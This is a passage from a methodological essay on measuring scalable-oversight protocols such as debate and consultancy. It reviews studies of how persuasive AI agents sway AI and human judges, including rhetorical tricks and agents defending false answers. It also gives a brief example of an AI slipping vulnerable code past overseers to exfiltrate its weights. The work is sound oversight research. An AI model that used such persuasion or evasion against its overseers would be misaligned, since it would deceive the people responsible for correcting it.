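Recalibration helped only where the judge's confidence was far off. On the other two tasks, the judge was already well calibrated, and the fitted T mostly reflected chance. With fewer than a hundred questions per protocol, it may be better to report the benchmark, which needs only the accuracy.

The right score for comparing protocols depends on what the overseer will be able to do. Fitting T requires an answer key, which a real overseer may not have. Without one, the unadjusted log score describes what the overseer would get. The recalibrated score shows how much information the judge's probabilities could give an overseer who knew how to interpret its confidence. A protocol that leads only after recalibration is worth pursuing, but its percentages aren't yet safe to rely on.

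### Can one number combine both?

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) proposed a single measure that combines how often a judge is misled with how confident it is in the wrong answer. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions about common misconceptions. For each question, one copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally and another argued forcefully for a false one, with no rebuttals. A third copy then chose between the two answers.

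The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer, which is 1 minus accuracy. The confidence-weighted version counts each question in proportion to the judge's confidence in its verdict:

weighted rate = (total confidence on wrong verdicts) / (total confidence on all verdicts)

Agarwal and Khanna calculated confidence by multiplying the judge's rating on a five-point scale by the token probability of its verdict. In their example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a token probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The product is lower than either factor and is not the probability of anything, so it can't be used in a log score.

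The weighted rate is meant to show how strongly a judge believes falsehoods, but it does not detect uniform overconfidence, the most common fault of model judges. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and equally confident on all of them. Its weighted rate is 20% whether that confidence is 80%, 94% or 98%, because the confidence appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Its log score falls from -0.50 to -0.85 over the same range.

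The weighted rate can also reward a judge for exaggerating the differences in its confidence, so it is not a proper score. A well-calibrated judge that is 90% confident on half of 100 questions and 60% confident on the other half has a weighted rate of 22.0%. If it instead reports 99% and 51%, its weighted rate improves to 20.2%, while its log score correctly gets worse, from -0.50 to -0.58.

Some of the published results are still informative. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when the agents wrote 90 to 120 words. Phi-4, the model whose stated confidence fell least when it was wrong, had a comparatively low and steady weighted rate with longer arguments. The formula allows this because it adds no extra penalty when a judge is equally confident in all its verdicts.

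The ratio of the weighted override rate to the plain one equals the judge's average confidence on wrong verdicts divided by its average confidence on all verdicts. If the weighted rate is lower, as in the example with 22% against 25%, the judge was less confident on average when it was wrong. If it is higher, the judge was more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones, and accepting only its most confident answers could make the overseer's results worse.

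## Measuring how far the protocol moved the judge

A protocol can change all of a judge's beliefs without changing either score. Suppose a judge states its probabilities on ten questions, reads a debate on each, and then states them again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p on eight of the questions | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| p on the other two | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Log score | -0.526 | -0.526 |
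| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.166 |

After the debates, every probability had moved about 0.2 further in the direction the judge already leaned. The judge was right on 80% of the questions both times, but its confidence in its verdicts rose from 70% to about 90%. Its confidence went from ten points below its accuracy to about ten points above, and the log score here penalises both errors about equally. Because neither accuracy nor the log score changed much, someone who compared only those scores would wrongly conclude that the judge had ignored the debates.

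### Recording the belief before and after

The remedy is to ask for p on the same question before and after the protocol, and to report:

- the signed shift, which is the average of p after minus p before, so that a positive number means movement towards the correct answer
- the absolute shift, which is the average size of the change regardless of direction
- a table of verdicts, with the number that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right

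In the example, the signed shift is 0.122 and the absolute shift is 0.198. The debates moved the judge a good deal but changed none of its ten verdicts.

The signed shift can be positive even if the judge hasn't improved. It equals the change in the average of p, which rewards exaggeration, as the discussion of accuracy explained. This judge gained 0.122 just by becoming more confident in all its answers, because it was right more often than wrong.

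The readings before and after the protocol have to be about the same question. In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked human judges about one claim before a debate and a related claim afterwards, to test whether what they learned carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. About 20% of the judges were wrong the first time and right the second, but some of them may have found the second claim easier.

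### Shifts in p, log p and log-odds

The size of a shift depends heavily on the scale.

| Change in p | Shift in p | Shift in log p | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

The shift in p is the easiest to explain, and no single question can contribute more than 1. However, a move from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as slightly larger than one from 0.90 to 0.99, although the second cuts the judge's doubt to a tenth of what it was.

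The average shift in log p is the change in the log score. (Michael and colleagues reported this shift in bits per round, using base 2 and dividing by the number of rounds.) Of these averages, only this one tracks a proper score, so it is the one to use when deciding whether the protocol helped. It is zero in the opening example.

Log-odds are symmetric around a probability of 0.5. In the example, the signed shift in log-odds is 0.83 and the absolute shift is 1.33. The signed average rewards exaggeration even more than the average of p does, because log-odds have no upper limit. The advantage of log-odds is that they measure how much evidence the judge took from the transcript.

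### Why log-odds measure evidence

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a perfectly consistent judge should hold after reading a transcript. For the aircraft question:

odds after = odds before × P(transcript if commercial flight) / P(transcript if test flight)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable this transcript would be under each answer. Taking logarithms gives:

log-odds after - log-odds before = log(likelihood ratio)

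The right-hand side does not depend on the judge's initial belief. Suppose one judge gives the commercial flight a probability of 0.30 before the debate and 0.60 after it. The odds rise from 3/7 to 3/2, a factor of 3.5, so the log-odds rise by 1.25. A second judge who started at 0.70 and took the same evidence from the debate would end at 0.89. The probability rises by 0.30 for the first judge and 0.19 for the second, but the log-odds rise by 1.25 for both.

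What counts as evidence depends on the protocol. If a coin toss decides which answer a consultant defends, the fact that it defends the commercial flight is not evidence, and a Bayesian judge would move only because the arguments were better or worse than expected. In open consultancy, the agent chooses which answer to defend, so its choice is itself evidence. If the agent picks the correct answer 84% of the time, whichever answer is correct, its choice alone should raise the judge's log-odds on that answer by log(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66.

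Real judges do not follow Bayes' rule closely. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. After a model had answered, they gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, advice from a source that is right 70% of the time should shift log-odds by 0.85 toward the advice, whatever the starting belief. The models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. A shift in log-odds therefore measures how strongly the judge responded to the transcript, which may be more or less than the evidence in it justified.

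Near 0 and 1, small errors in p become large errors in log-odds. If a judge reports whole percentages, 99% could represent anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds. At 50%, the same rounding covers a range of only 0.04. A report of exactly 0% or 100% makes the shift infinite, so the experimenter has to limit p at both ends, and the limit then determines the size of the shift. A move from 0.5 to certainty counts as 2.9 if p can't exceed 0.95, and as 6.9 if it can't exceed 0.999. The median shift is useful alongside the mean because a few extreme answers hardly affect the median.

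### Predicting the shift from the prior

Bayesian judges also can't predict which way they will move. A judge who expects to be surer of the commercial flight after reading the debate should be surer already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test that needs no answer key. They fit a straight line to the shifts:

shift = intercept + slope × prior

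Bayes' rule predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

The prior and the shift must both refer to a fixed answer, such as answer A, rather than to the correct answer, because a Bayesian judge who learns anything will move towards the correct answer on average. If A is correct on half of the questions in the opening example, the slope is 0.99, so for each additional 0.10 of prior belief in A, the judge moves about 0.10 further towards A on average.

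He and colleagues applied the test to models reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a debate between a model and a copy of itself. They found widespread positive slopes, and on forecasting questions, where the outcome later became known, steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores.

A positive slope can also have a harmless cause. The judge in the example was underconfident at first, so a somewhat higher confidence in the answer it already favored was justified. If it had stopped at 80% confidence, the slope would still have been 0.5, but its log score would have risen from -0.526 to -0.500. The test is most informative for judges whose priors are well calibrated.

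### Does asking for a prior anchor the judge?

Once judges have committed to an answer, they may stick to it. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its first answer in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see the first one and 13.1% when it could. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and the advice was neutral or agreed with it.

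An experimenter can easily avoid this problem with an AI judge by asking for the prior in one conversation and running the protocol in a new one, so that the judge has no record of its earlier answer. This is impossible with human judges, who remember their answers. If they react as these models did, before-and-after studies will tend to understate how far a protocol would have moved someone who had not already committed to an answer.

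Alternatively, the experimenter can randomly assign judges to two groups, ask one for p without any protocol and the other only after the protocol, and compare the averages. No judge then has a stated prior to defend, but differences between the groups add noise, and the experimenter can't compute the absolute shift or the table of verdicts. In the opening example, separate groups would show that confidence had risen, but not whether any verdicts had changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

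A compromise is to ask a random half of the judges for a prior before all of them go through the protocol. The paired shifts come from the half that was asked. If that half's final answers differ from the other half's by more than chance would explain, asking for a prior affected the final answers.

Some judges also change their answers for no reason. A person who is guessing will often guess differently the second time, and a model that samples its answers may too. Kumaran and colleagues therefore included runs with no advice and no visible first answer, to measure how often the model changed its answer. An oversight experiment can do the same by asking the judge some questions twice with no transcript in between.

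### When changed verdicts cancel out

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured human judges' views before and after 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. Each judge gave a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100, questioned GPT-4o agents over three rounds, and then gave both again.

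The judge's accuracy fell slightly under consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and rose under debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%. The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the verdicts.

| Protocol | Right both times | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 190 | 85 | 79 | 94 |
| Debate | 240 | 43 | 74 | 91 |

Consultancy changed 164 verdicts, more than a third of the total, with almost as many changed for the better as for the worse. In 133 of those cases, the judge switched to the answer the consultant was defending. Consultancy was the more influential protocol, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would think it had no effect.

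The Brier score, however, worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 under consultancy and improved from 0.272 to 0.231 under debate. Judges became more confident after consultancy even when they stayed wrong. Among those with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20 points, compared with 10 under debate.

Before the sessions, these Brier scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%, although the judges were right more than 60% of the time. Overconfidence is one reason, but the confidence scale may also have distorted the scores. Some judges gave a confidence below 40 in the verdict they had just chosen, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers. They probably meant that they were unsure. Asking for the probability that the claim is true would have avoided the ambiguity.

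Rahman and colleagues combined verdicts and confidence into a truth-aligned confidence shift, in which confidence counts as positive for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one. They reported the shift separately for the two groups of judges.

| Judges' views | Protocol | Truth-aligned shift | Moved towards the truth | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Consultancy | -12.6 | 47.1% | 38.3% |
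| Mainstream | Debate | +15.3 | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | +6.9 | 50.2% | 34.8% |
| Sceptical | Debate | +14.6 | 60.2% | 28.2% |

Debate moved both groups towards the truth by about the same amount. Consultancy moved the mainstream judges away from it (p = 0.05), while the sceptics' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the mainstream group's loss came from sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. In those sessions, mainstream judges gave in 46 times out of 76, and sceptics 25 times out of 64.

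The debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges, which weakens the comparison between the protocols. The debates came second, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges began with nearly the same accuracy as the judges in the consultancies, so they did not know more about the claims, but they may have been better at learning from a transcript.

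### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI judges that used a similar design but stricter separation. Each person took part in only one session, and the agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the human verdicts with those from Rahman and colleagues, as shares of the judges who started out right or wrong.

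| Study | Protocol | Right verdicts abandoned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong verdicts at least as often as debate did. Debate did better overall because far fewer people abandoned a right answer. That makes sense if a single persuasive agent can talk people out of right and wrong beliefs alike, while an opponent gives those who were right a reason to keep their answer. The numbers in the second study are small, but its agreement with the first is encouraging.

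These shares also help correct for the debate group's lower starting accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. If the consultancy group's 41 judges who started out right and 39 who started out wrong had switched at the debate group's rates, their accuracy would have risen by about 12 points, from 51% to 63%. The debate group's actual gain was 16 points.

The human judges' average confidence rose more after consultancy, which had not made them more accurate, than after debate, which had. It went from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

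As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident in every condition, even those in which it became more accurate. In the runs with an assigned belief, consultancy changed a quarter of its 400 verdicts, 57 for the worse and 43 for the better. Debate changed 14% of 396 verdicts, with nearly equal numbers for the worse and for the better.

GPT-5.2 is an even clearer case of changes that cancel out. With beliefs assigned in the same way, debate pushed the model towards whatever the prompt told it to believe, but its accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%. Among the runs with a true belief, 26 verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. Among those with a false belief, 28 changed from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

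Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 60% overall and from 4% to 20% in the runs with a false belief. In runs with no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

An assigned belief is only a rough substitute for a real one. The prompt told the judge to answer from a given perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the movement may reflect how each model weighed those two instructions.

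### Measuring movement without a prior

The other study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), used separate groups to test whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective puzzle, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then chose a side, without having stated a belief before the debate.

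The researchers began with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's later speeches, leaving the opponent's unchanged, to exploit a known weakness in human judgment: fixing on an early fact, overlooking fallacies, being impressed by jargon, or preferring longer arguments. They did this for each side in turn, so the tricks supported the truth in half of the rewritten debates and a falsehood in the other half.

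| Side using the tricks | People | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A's share of the verdicts was 17.2 percentage points higher when side A used the tricks than when side B did. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the manipulated side. They also express this shift as 0.366 in log-odds. Because that figure describes a group's share of verdicts, it doesn't measure how much evidence a typical judge took from the tricks. The same shift could have come from a few people changing their minds completely or from many wavering slightly.

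As in the opening example, but now with real people, accuracy did not reflect this. Calculated from the published counts, it was 51.4% in the ordinary debates and 51.5% in the manipulated ones, because the tricks helped the correct answer as often as they hurt it.

Side A did best when neither side used tricks (the first row of the table). Compared with those debates, side B gained about 21 points from the tricks and side A gained nothing. With 72 people, the baseline is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so this may be chance. The study is good evidence that it matters which side uses the tricks, but weaker evidence of how much the tricks add to a plain argument.

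Liu and colleagues also filtered the dialogues before the human study. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the stories were. Separating the two explanations would require running every story in both orders.

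## Comparing the judge's belief when the agent argues for the true and the false answer

A judge who believes everything an agent says can get an excellent score if the agent usually tells the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this case to argue that neither the log score nor accuracy is enough to compare oversight protocols. They instead have the same agent argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and compare how much the judge believes the agent in each.

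### A judge who believes everything

Suppose an agent chooses its own answers and is right on 95% of questions. The judge checks nothing and always gives the agent's answer a probability of 95%. This judge has an accuracy of 95%, a log score of -0.20 and perfect calibration. It would give the same probability to a false answer if the agent lied, so the protocol gives the agent no reason to be honest.

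A second judge reads the arguments critically. It gives the true answer a probability of 0.80 when the agent argues for it, and the false answer 0.60 when the agent argues for that instead. The figures for both judges are invented.

| Judge | Belief in a true answer the agent defends | Belief in a false answer the agent defends | Log score, agent right 95% of the time | Log score, agent right half the time |
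|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | -0.199 | -1.524 |
| Reads critically | 0.80 | 0.60 | -0.258 | -0.570 |

Both judges always side with the agent, so they have the same accuracy: 95% with the mostly truthful agent and 50% with the other. The credulous judge gets the better log score as long as the agent is mostly truthful. Each judge behaves the same way in both of the last two columns, so the change in its scores comes entirely from the agent's honesty, which the protocol may not have affected.

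*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with human judges. Each of 192 people answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, and could question a language model whose own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their beliefs moved less towards the model's answer than the other half's (1.07 in log-odds against 1.60), and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was similar in the two groups.

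However, people who had not read both arguments had a better Brier score (0.329 against 0.376), even though they were worse at catching the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues attribute the better score to deference, since this group trusted the model more and the model was right 75% of the time.

### Baselines that are easy to beat

The usual baselines, an unaided judge and consultancy with assigned answers, don't solve this problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge who simply trusted a mostly truthful agent would beat both.

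The human judges in the experiment on law, medicine and Lojban were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer the model gave, and this 4-point shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their accuracy was 74%, or 73% if they also received research suggestions from the model. Ten people who had only web search also reached 73%. On average, the research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The 74% accuracy alone doesn't show whether it came from careful research or from accepting GPT-4's answers.

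In assigned consultancy, the agent defends a false answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it is right only half the time. Developers would not want to use such an agent, and a protocol that beats assigned consultancy may still be worse than trusting an ordinary model. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy instead.

In a reply to Roger's *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had used assigned consultancy defended it by pointing out that a judge can defer to a model known to be 90% accurate and be right 90% of the time "while not supervising it at all". If the agent is equally likely to defend either answer, deferring to it does no better than chance, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from the transcript. The researcher had never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers.

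This is a good defence for an experimenter who wants to know how much a judge can learn from a protocol, but it doesn't help a developer deciding whether debate is worth using. For that decision, the experimenter should add a third baseline, the accuracy of always accepting the agent's own answer, which requires only the agent's answers and the answer key.

### Subtracting one belief from the other

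Agent score difference needs two runs of the protocol on each question. In the first, the agent argues that the supersonic aircraft was on a commercial flight, which is true. In the second, the same agent argues to the same judge, who has no memory of the first run, that it was on a test flight. Let t be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the first run, and f the probability it gives to the false answer after the second. Then:

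agent score difference = log t - log f

For the critical judge in the table, this is log 0.8 - log 0.6 = 0.29. For the credulous judge, it is log 0.95 - log 0.95 = 0. The value is positive if the judge believes the agent more when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one, and negative if the reverse holds. The experimenter makes the agent argue for both answers, so the measure doesn't depend on how often the agent would have been truthful. The shifts in the previous section compare the judge's belief before and after one session, whereas this measure compares the judge's final beliefs in two sessions.

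Roger's argument for open consultancy, made a year earlier, depends on the same comparison because it assumes that the truth is easier to defend. Roger adds that a small advantage can be enough. If true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reaction to any single argument varies a lot, a debate in Roger's simplified model would find the truth barely more than half the time. But an agent that couldn't foresee the judge's reactions would still do best by always defending the truth.

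Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 debate study with human judges, replied that true arguments may not be more convincing in consultancy. A capable model can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them may accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, so the judge's beliefs in the two answers sum to one, while in consultancy both can be close to one. Experimenters can use agent score difference to measure whether true arguments are more convincing to a particular judge under a particular protocol.

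### The debate and Brier versions

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, a single run is enough. The first run has one copy defending the commercial flight and the other defending the test flight, and so does the second run. Only the copy that the experimenter calls "the agent" has changed. If the judge gives the commercial flight a probability of p, then t = p and f = 1 - p, so:

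agent score difference = log p - log(1 - p) = log(p / (1 - p))

This is the judge's log-odds on the correct answer. The shortcut fails if the debaters are different models or speak in turn, because switching sides then also changes which model argues for each answer or which answer is argued first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that judges strongly favoured whichever debater spoke second. If the agent speaks second in both runs, this bias raises both t and f, and part of it cancels in the subtraction.

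For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with negative Brier scores. Their published values fit Brier's original version, which doubles the squared error, so the agent scores -2(1 - t)² in the first run and -2(1 - f)² in the second. The difference is:

2(1 - f)² - 2(1 - t)² = 2(t - f)(2 - t - f)

If t and f sum to one, the last bracket equals 1 and the result is 2(t - f). This applies to the unaided judge and to simultaneous debate. The result is also 2(t - f) for every other protocol if the judge only reports 0 or 1, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. The measure runs from -2 to 2, and a judge who always answers 0.5 scores zero.

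If the judge reports only 0 or 1, the agent score difference is accuracy on a different scale. The judge's accuracy over the two runs is (t + 1 - f) / 2, where t and f are now shares of questions, so the agent score difference is 4 × accuracy - 2. Both measures therefore rank protocols tested this way in the same order. Making the agent defend both answers equally often protects the experimenter from a credulous judge, whichever of the two measures is used.

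When the judge does report probabilities, overconfidence raises the agent score difference. Take an unaided judge who is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence. The average p is 0.68, which gives an agent score difference of 0.72. If the judge kept every verdict but claimed certainty, the difference would rise to 1.20. In one sense this is correct, because an agent rewarded according to the judge's belief would gain more by arguing for the truth with such a judge, but it doesn't mean that the judge knows more.

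Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also report an expected agent score and an expected judge score. Both assume that the agent chooses which answer to argue for and is more likely to choose the one the judge would believe more strongly. The expected agent score is the average score the agent would then receive, and the expected judge score is the average score of the judge's probabilities against the answer key. In the example, the overconfident judge would have a worse expected judge score (-0.40) than the honest one (-0.32).

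### The test on school mathematics

The experiment used 100 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each problem needed a wrong answer as well as the right one, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote at least three flawed solutions per problem and chose the most plausible. It was instructed to prefer mistakes of method to arithmetic errors, because some of the agents had calculators.

GPT-4o mini was the judge throughout. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. All these models are from 2024. Besides debate, consultancy and the unaided judge, the experiment included a protocol called "propaganda", in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions.

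| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | -0.158 to -0.142 |
| Unaided judge | 1.235 | -0.238 |
| One-sided argument | 1.229 | -0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | -0.629 to -0.545 |

Higher is better in both columns. Always answering 0.5 gives an expected judge score of -0.5, so GPT-4o mini would have scored higher by ignoring the consultant and answering 0.5 every time. Debate scored highest on both measures, and its four versions (two or four turns, with simultaneous or alternating speeches) differed very little.

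No agent speaks in the unaided condition, so its value of 1.235 reflects what GPT-4o mini could work out alone. The judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.81, so an agent rewarded for the judge's belief in its answer would gain by backing the true one even if it said nothing. The value for debate is informative only in comparison with this baseline, though the unaided judge may be too easy to beat. Debate raised the value by 0.13 to 0.19, and in the simultaneous versions the average probability rose to about 0.85.

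The one-sided argument shows that the expected judge score can reveal harm that the agent score difference doesn't show. The agent score difference is practically the same as for the unaided judge, but the expected judge score is clearly worse, at -0.341 compared with -0.238. Reading a single argument made the judge's beliefs less accurate, while the agent's advantage from arguing for the true answer stayed about the same.

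The large gap between the one-sided argument and consultancy is harder to interpret. Both present one side, and consultancy also lets the judge's side ask questions, which should make lying more difficult. But the consultant was told that its arguments did not need to be correct and that its "sole goal" was to convince the judge. The agent writing the one-sided argument had the debaters' prompt, with instructions to expect an opponent and to look for a reading of the question that would make its answer right. Some of the gap may come from this difference, and giving both agents the same prompt would show whether it does.

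*Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, an earlier paper from 2024, used the same kind of question with four judges and seven debaters. Measured by accuracy, debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge and was only slightly better than consultancy. The new measure doesn't fully explain debate's better result in 2025, because the expected judge score improved too. The later experiment also had a different judge, longer debates and calculators, any of which might explain the change.

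Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive agents gain more from arguing for the true answer. They plotted each agent's score difference against its expected agent score and calculated the slope. All four versions of debate had positive slopes, from 0.7 to 2.0, while the slopes for consultancy ranged from -7.2 to 6.8. They took this as a sign that debate gives more capable agents a stronger incentive to be honest, but the evidence is weak because they tested only five agents. The one-sided argument, which nobody proposes as a method of oversight, had the steepest slope, at 12.1.

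### Can a model play the liar?

The measure assumes that an agent told to defend a false answer argues as well as one trying to deceive. If it argues worse, f is too low, and the protocol appears to favour the truth more than it does.

There are reasons to doubt the assumption. Recchia and colleagues note that a model trained to give truthful answers may not argue effectively for a wrong one. Carro and colleagues worried that, for the same reason, their debaters would drift towards the same position and only word it differently, so they required each debater to take a consistent position on the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

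The 2025 study that found an advantage for the second speaker also tested this directly, by identifying which positions the models preferred on subjective questions and then having them argue for and against those positions. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but in direct comparisons the arguments against their beliefs were rated higher in quality. The first result suggests that agent score difference overstates the advantage of the truth, at least where the model knows the right answer. The ratings suggest that poor writing alone does not explain why the arguments against the models' beliefs were less persuasive.

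Reading a sample of the transcripts in which the agent defended the false answer is an easy way to check whether f is reliable. If the agent openly concedes, argues half-heartedly or argues for a different answer, f is unreliable.

An experimenter can avoid asking the agent to act by using the agent's own mistakes. In the puzzle results of Elasky and colleagues, where the agent believed the wrong solutions it defended, Gemini 3 Flash approved 99% of correct solutions and 49% of wrong ones after open consultancy, and 100% and 22% after debate. Treating these shares as t and f gives an agent score difference of 1.00 for consultancy and 1.56 for debate. One weakness of this comparison is that the correct and wrong solutions belong to different puzzles, and the agent probably failed on the harder ones. Honest mistakes may also be easier to detect than deliberate deception.

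### Rare failures and wrong verdicts

Agent score difference is an average over questions, so a protocol can score well and still occasionally fail badly. On 100 questions, moving one question from the best possible value to the worst lowers the Brier version by 0.04, which is less than the spread among the four versions of debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an AI system that gets one piece of vulnerable code past its overseers and uses it to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. They suggest looking at the worst differences as well as the average. The single worst difference depends heavily on chance, so it is also useful to report the share of questions on which the difference is negative.

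In one-sided protocols, the logarithmic version is particularly insensitive to successful lies. If the judge's belief in a false answer rises from 0.60 to 1, the agent score difference falls by 0.51. If its belief in another false answer drops from 0.02 to 0.01, the difference rises by 0.69. The average therefore improves, even though the judge is now certain of one false answer and its belief in the other has barely changed. The Brier version has less of this problem, since the first change lowers it by 0.32 and the second raises it by only 0.04.

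The judge can also end up with the wrong answer when the agent score difference is high. A suspicious judge might give the true answer a probability of 0.30 when the agent defends it, and the false answer 0.10 when the agent defends that. The agent score difference is then log 3 = 1.10, nearly four times that of the critical judge at the start of this section. An agent that followed this incentive would always tell the truth, and the judge would reject its answer every time. People could then rely on the agent's answers, but the judge's verdicts would be wrong on every question.

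Kenton and colleagues, who compared open consultancy with open debate in 2024, discussed with Roger which of the two matters. Roger saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and would have trusted the agent's answer once training had made the agent as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues preferred to report the judge's verdict because they wanted to know what feedback the agent would receive in training. Agent score difference measures the direction of that feedback. If people will act on the verdicts, the experimenter still has to report the judge's accuracy or log score.

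### Replies and later use

Later studies have taken up the criticism of baselines more readily than they have adopted agent score difference. Recchia and colleagues cite the objection to assigned consultancy and compare their participants with simple deference, but they don't calculate agent score difference. They report something close to it, which is how far participants moved towards the model's answer when that answer was right and when it was wrong. The average movement in log-odds was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. The participants were therefore not entirely credulous, although even wrong answers moved them a long way. The comparison is imperfect because the model sometimes got a question wrong beforehand and then argued for the correct answer in conversation.

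In 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared protocols by accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues by macro-F1. Carro and colleagues mention the 2025 benchmark only as an example of giving agents tools that the judge lacks, but they ran consultancy once for each answer, as agent score difference requires. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4% before consultancy to 76.6% after it. If its verdicts are treated as all-or-nothing, the agent score difference fell from about 1.38 to 1.06, so an agent had less incentive to argue for the true answer after consultancy than before it.

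*Synthetic scalable oversight* raises a more basic objection to every measure that needs an answer key. Success on small problems with known answers doesn't guarantee that a protocol will still reward honesty on problems beyond human ability. The paper proposes simulating those harder problems. A random network of linked claims stands in for the arguments and evidence, and very small models learn to argue within it. Nobody has to instruct an agent to lie, because agents learn to lie in training if the protocol rewards it.

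So far, its developers have tested only cooperation between theorem-proving agents, and the debate version is a proposal. In that version, the correct answer is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument. A simulated debate could therefore show whether agents hide relevant arguments from the judge, but any error the judge would still make after seeing them all would count as the truth.

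## How many questions are needed, and how to report uncertainty

Every comparison between protocols uses a sample of questions, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how many questions to use, and afterwards report how much the result could have varied by chance.

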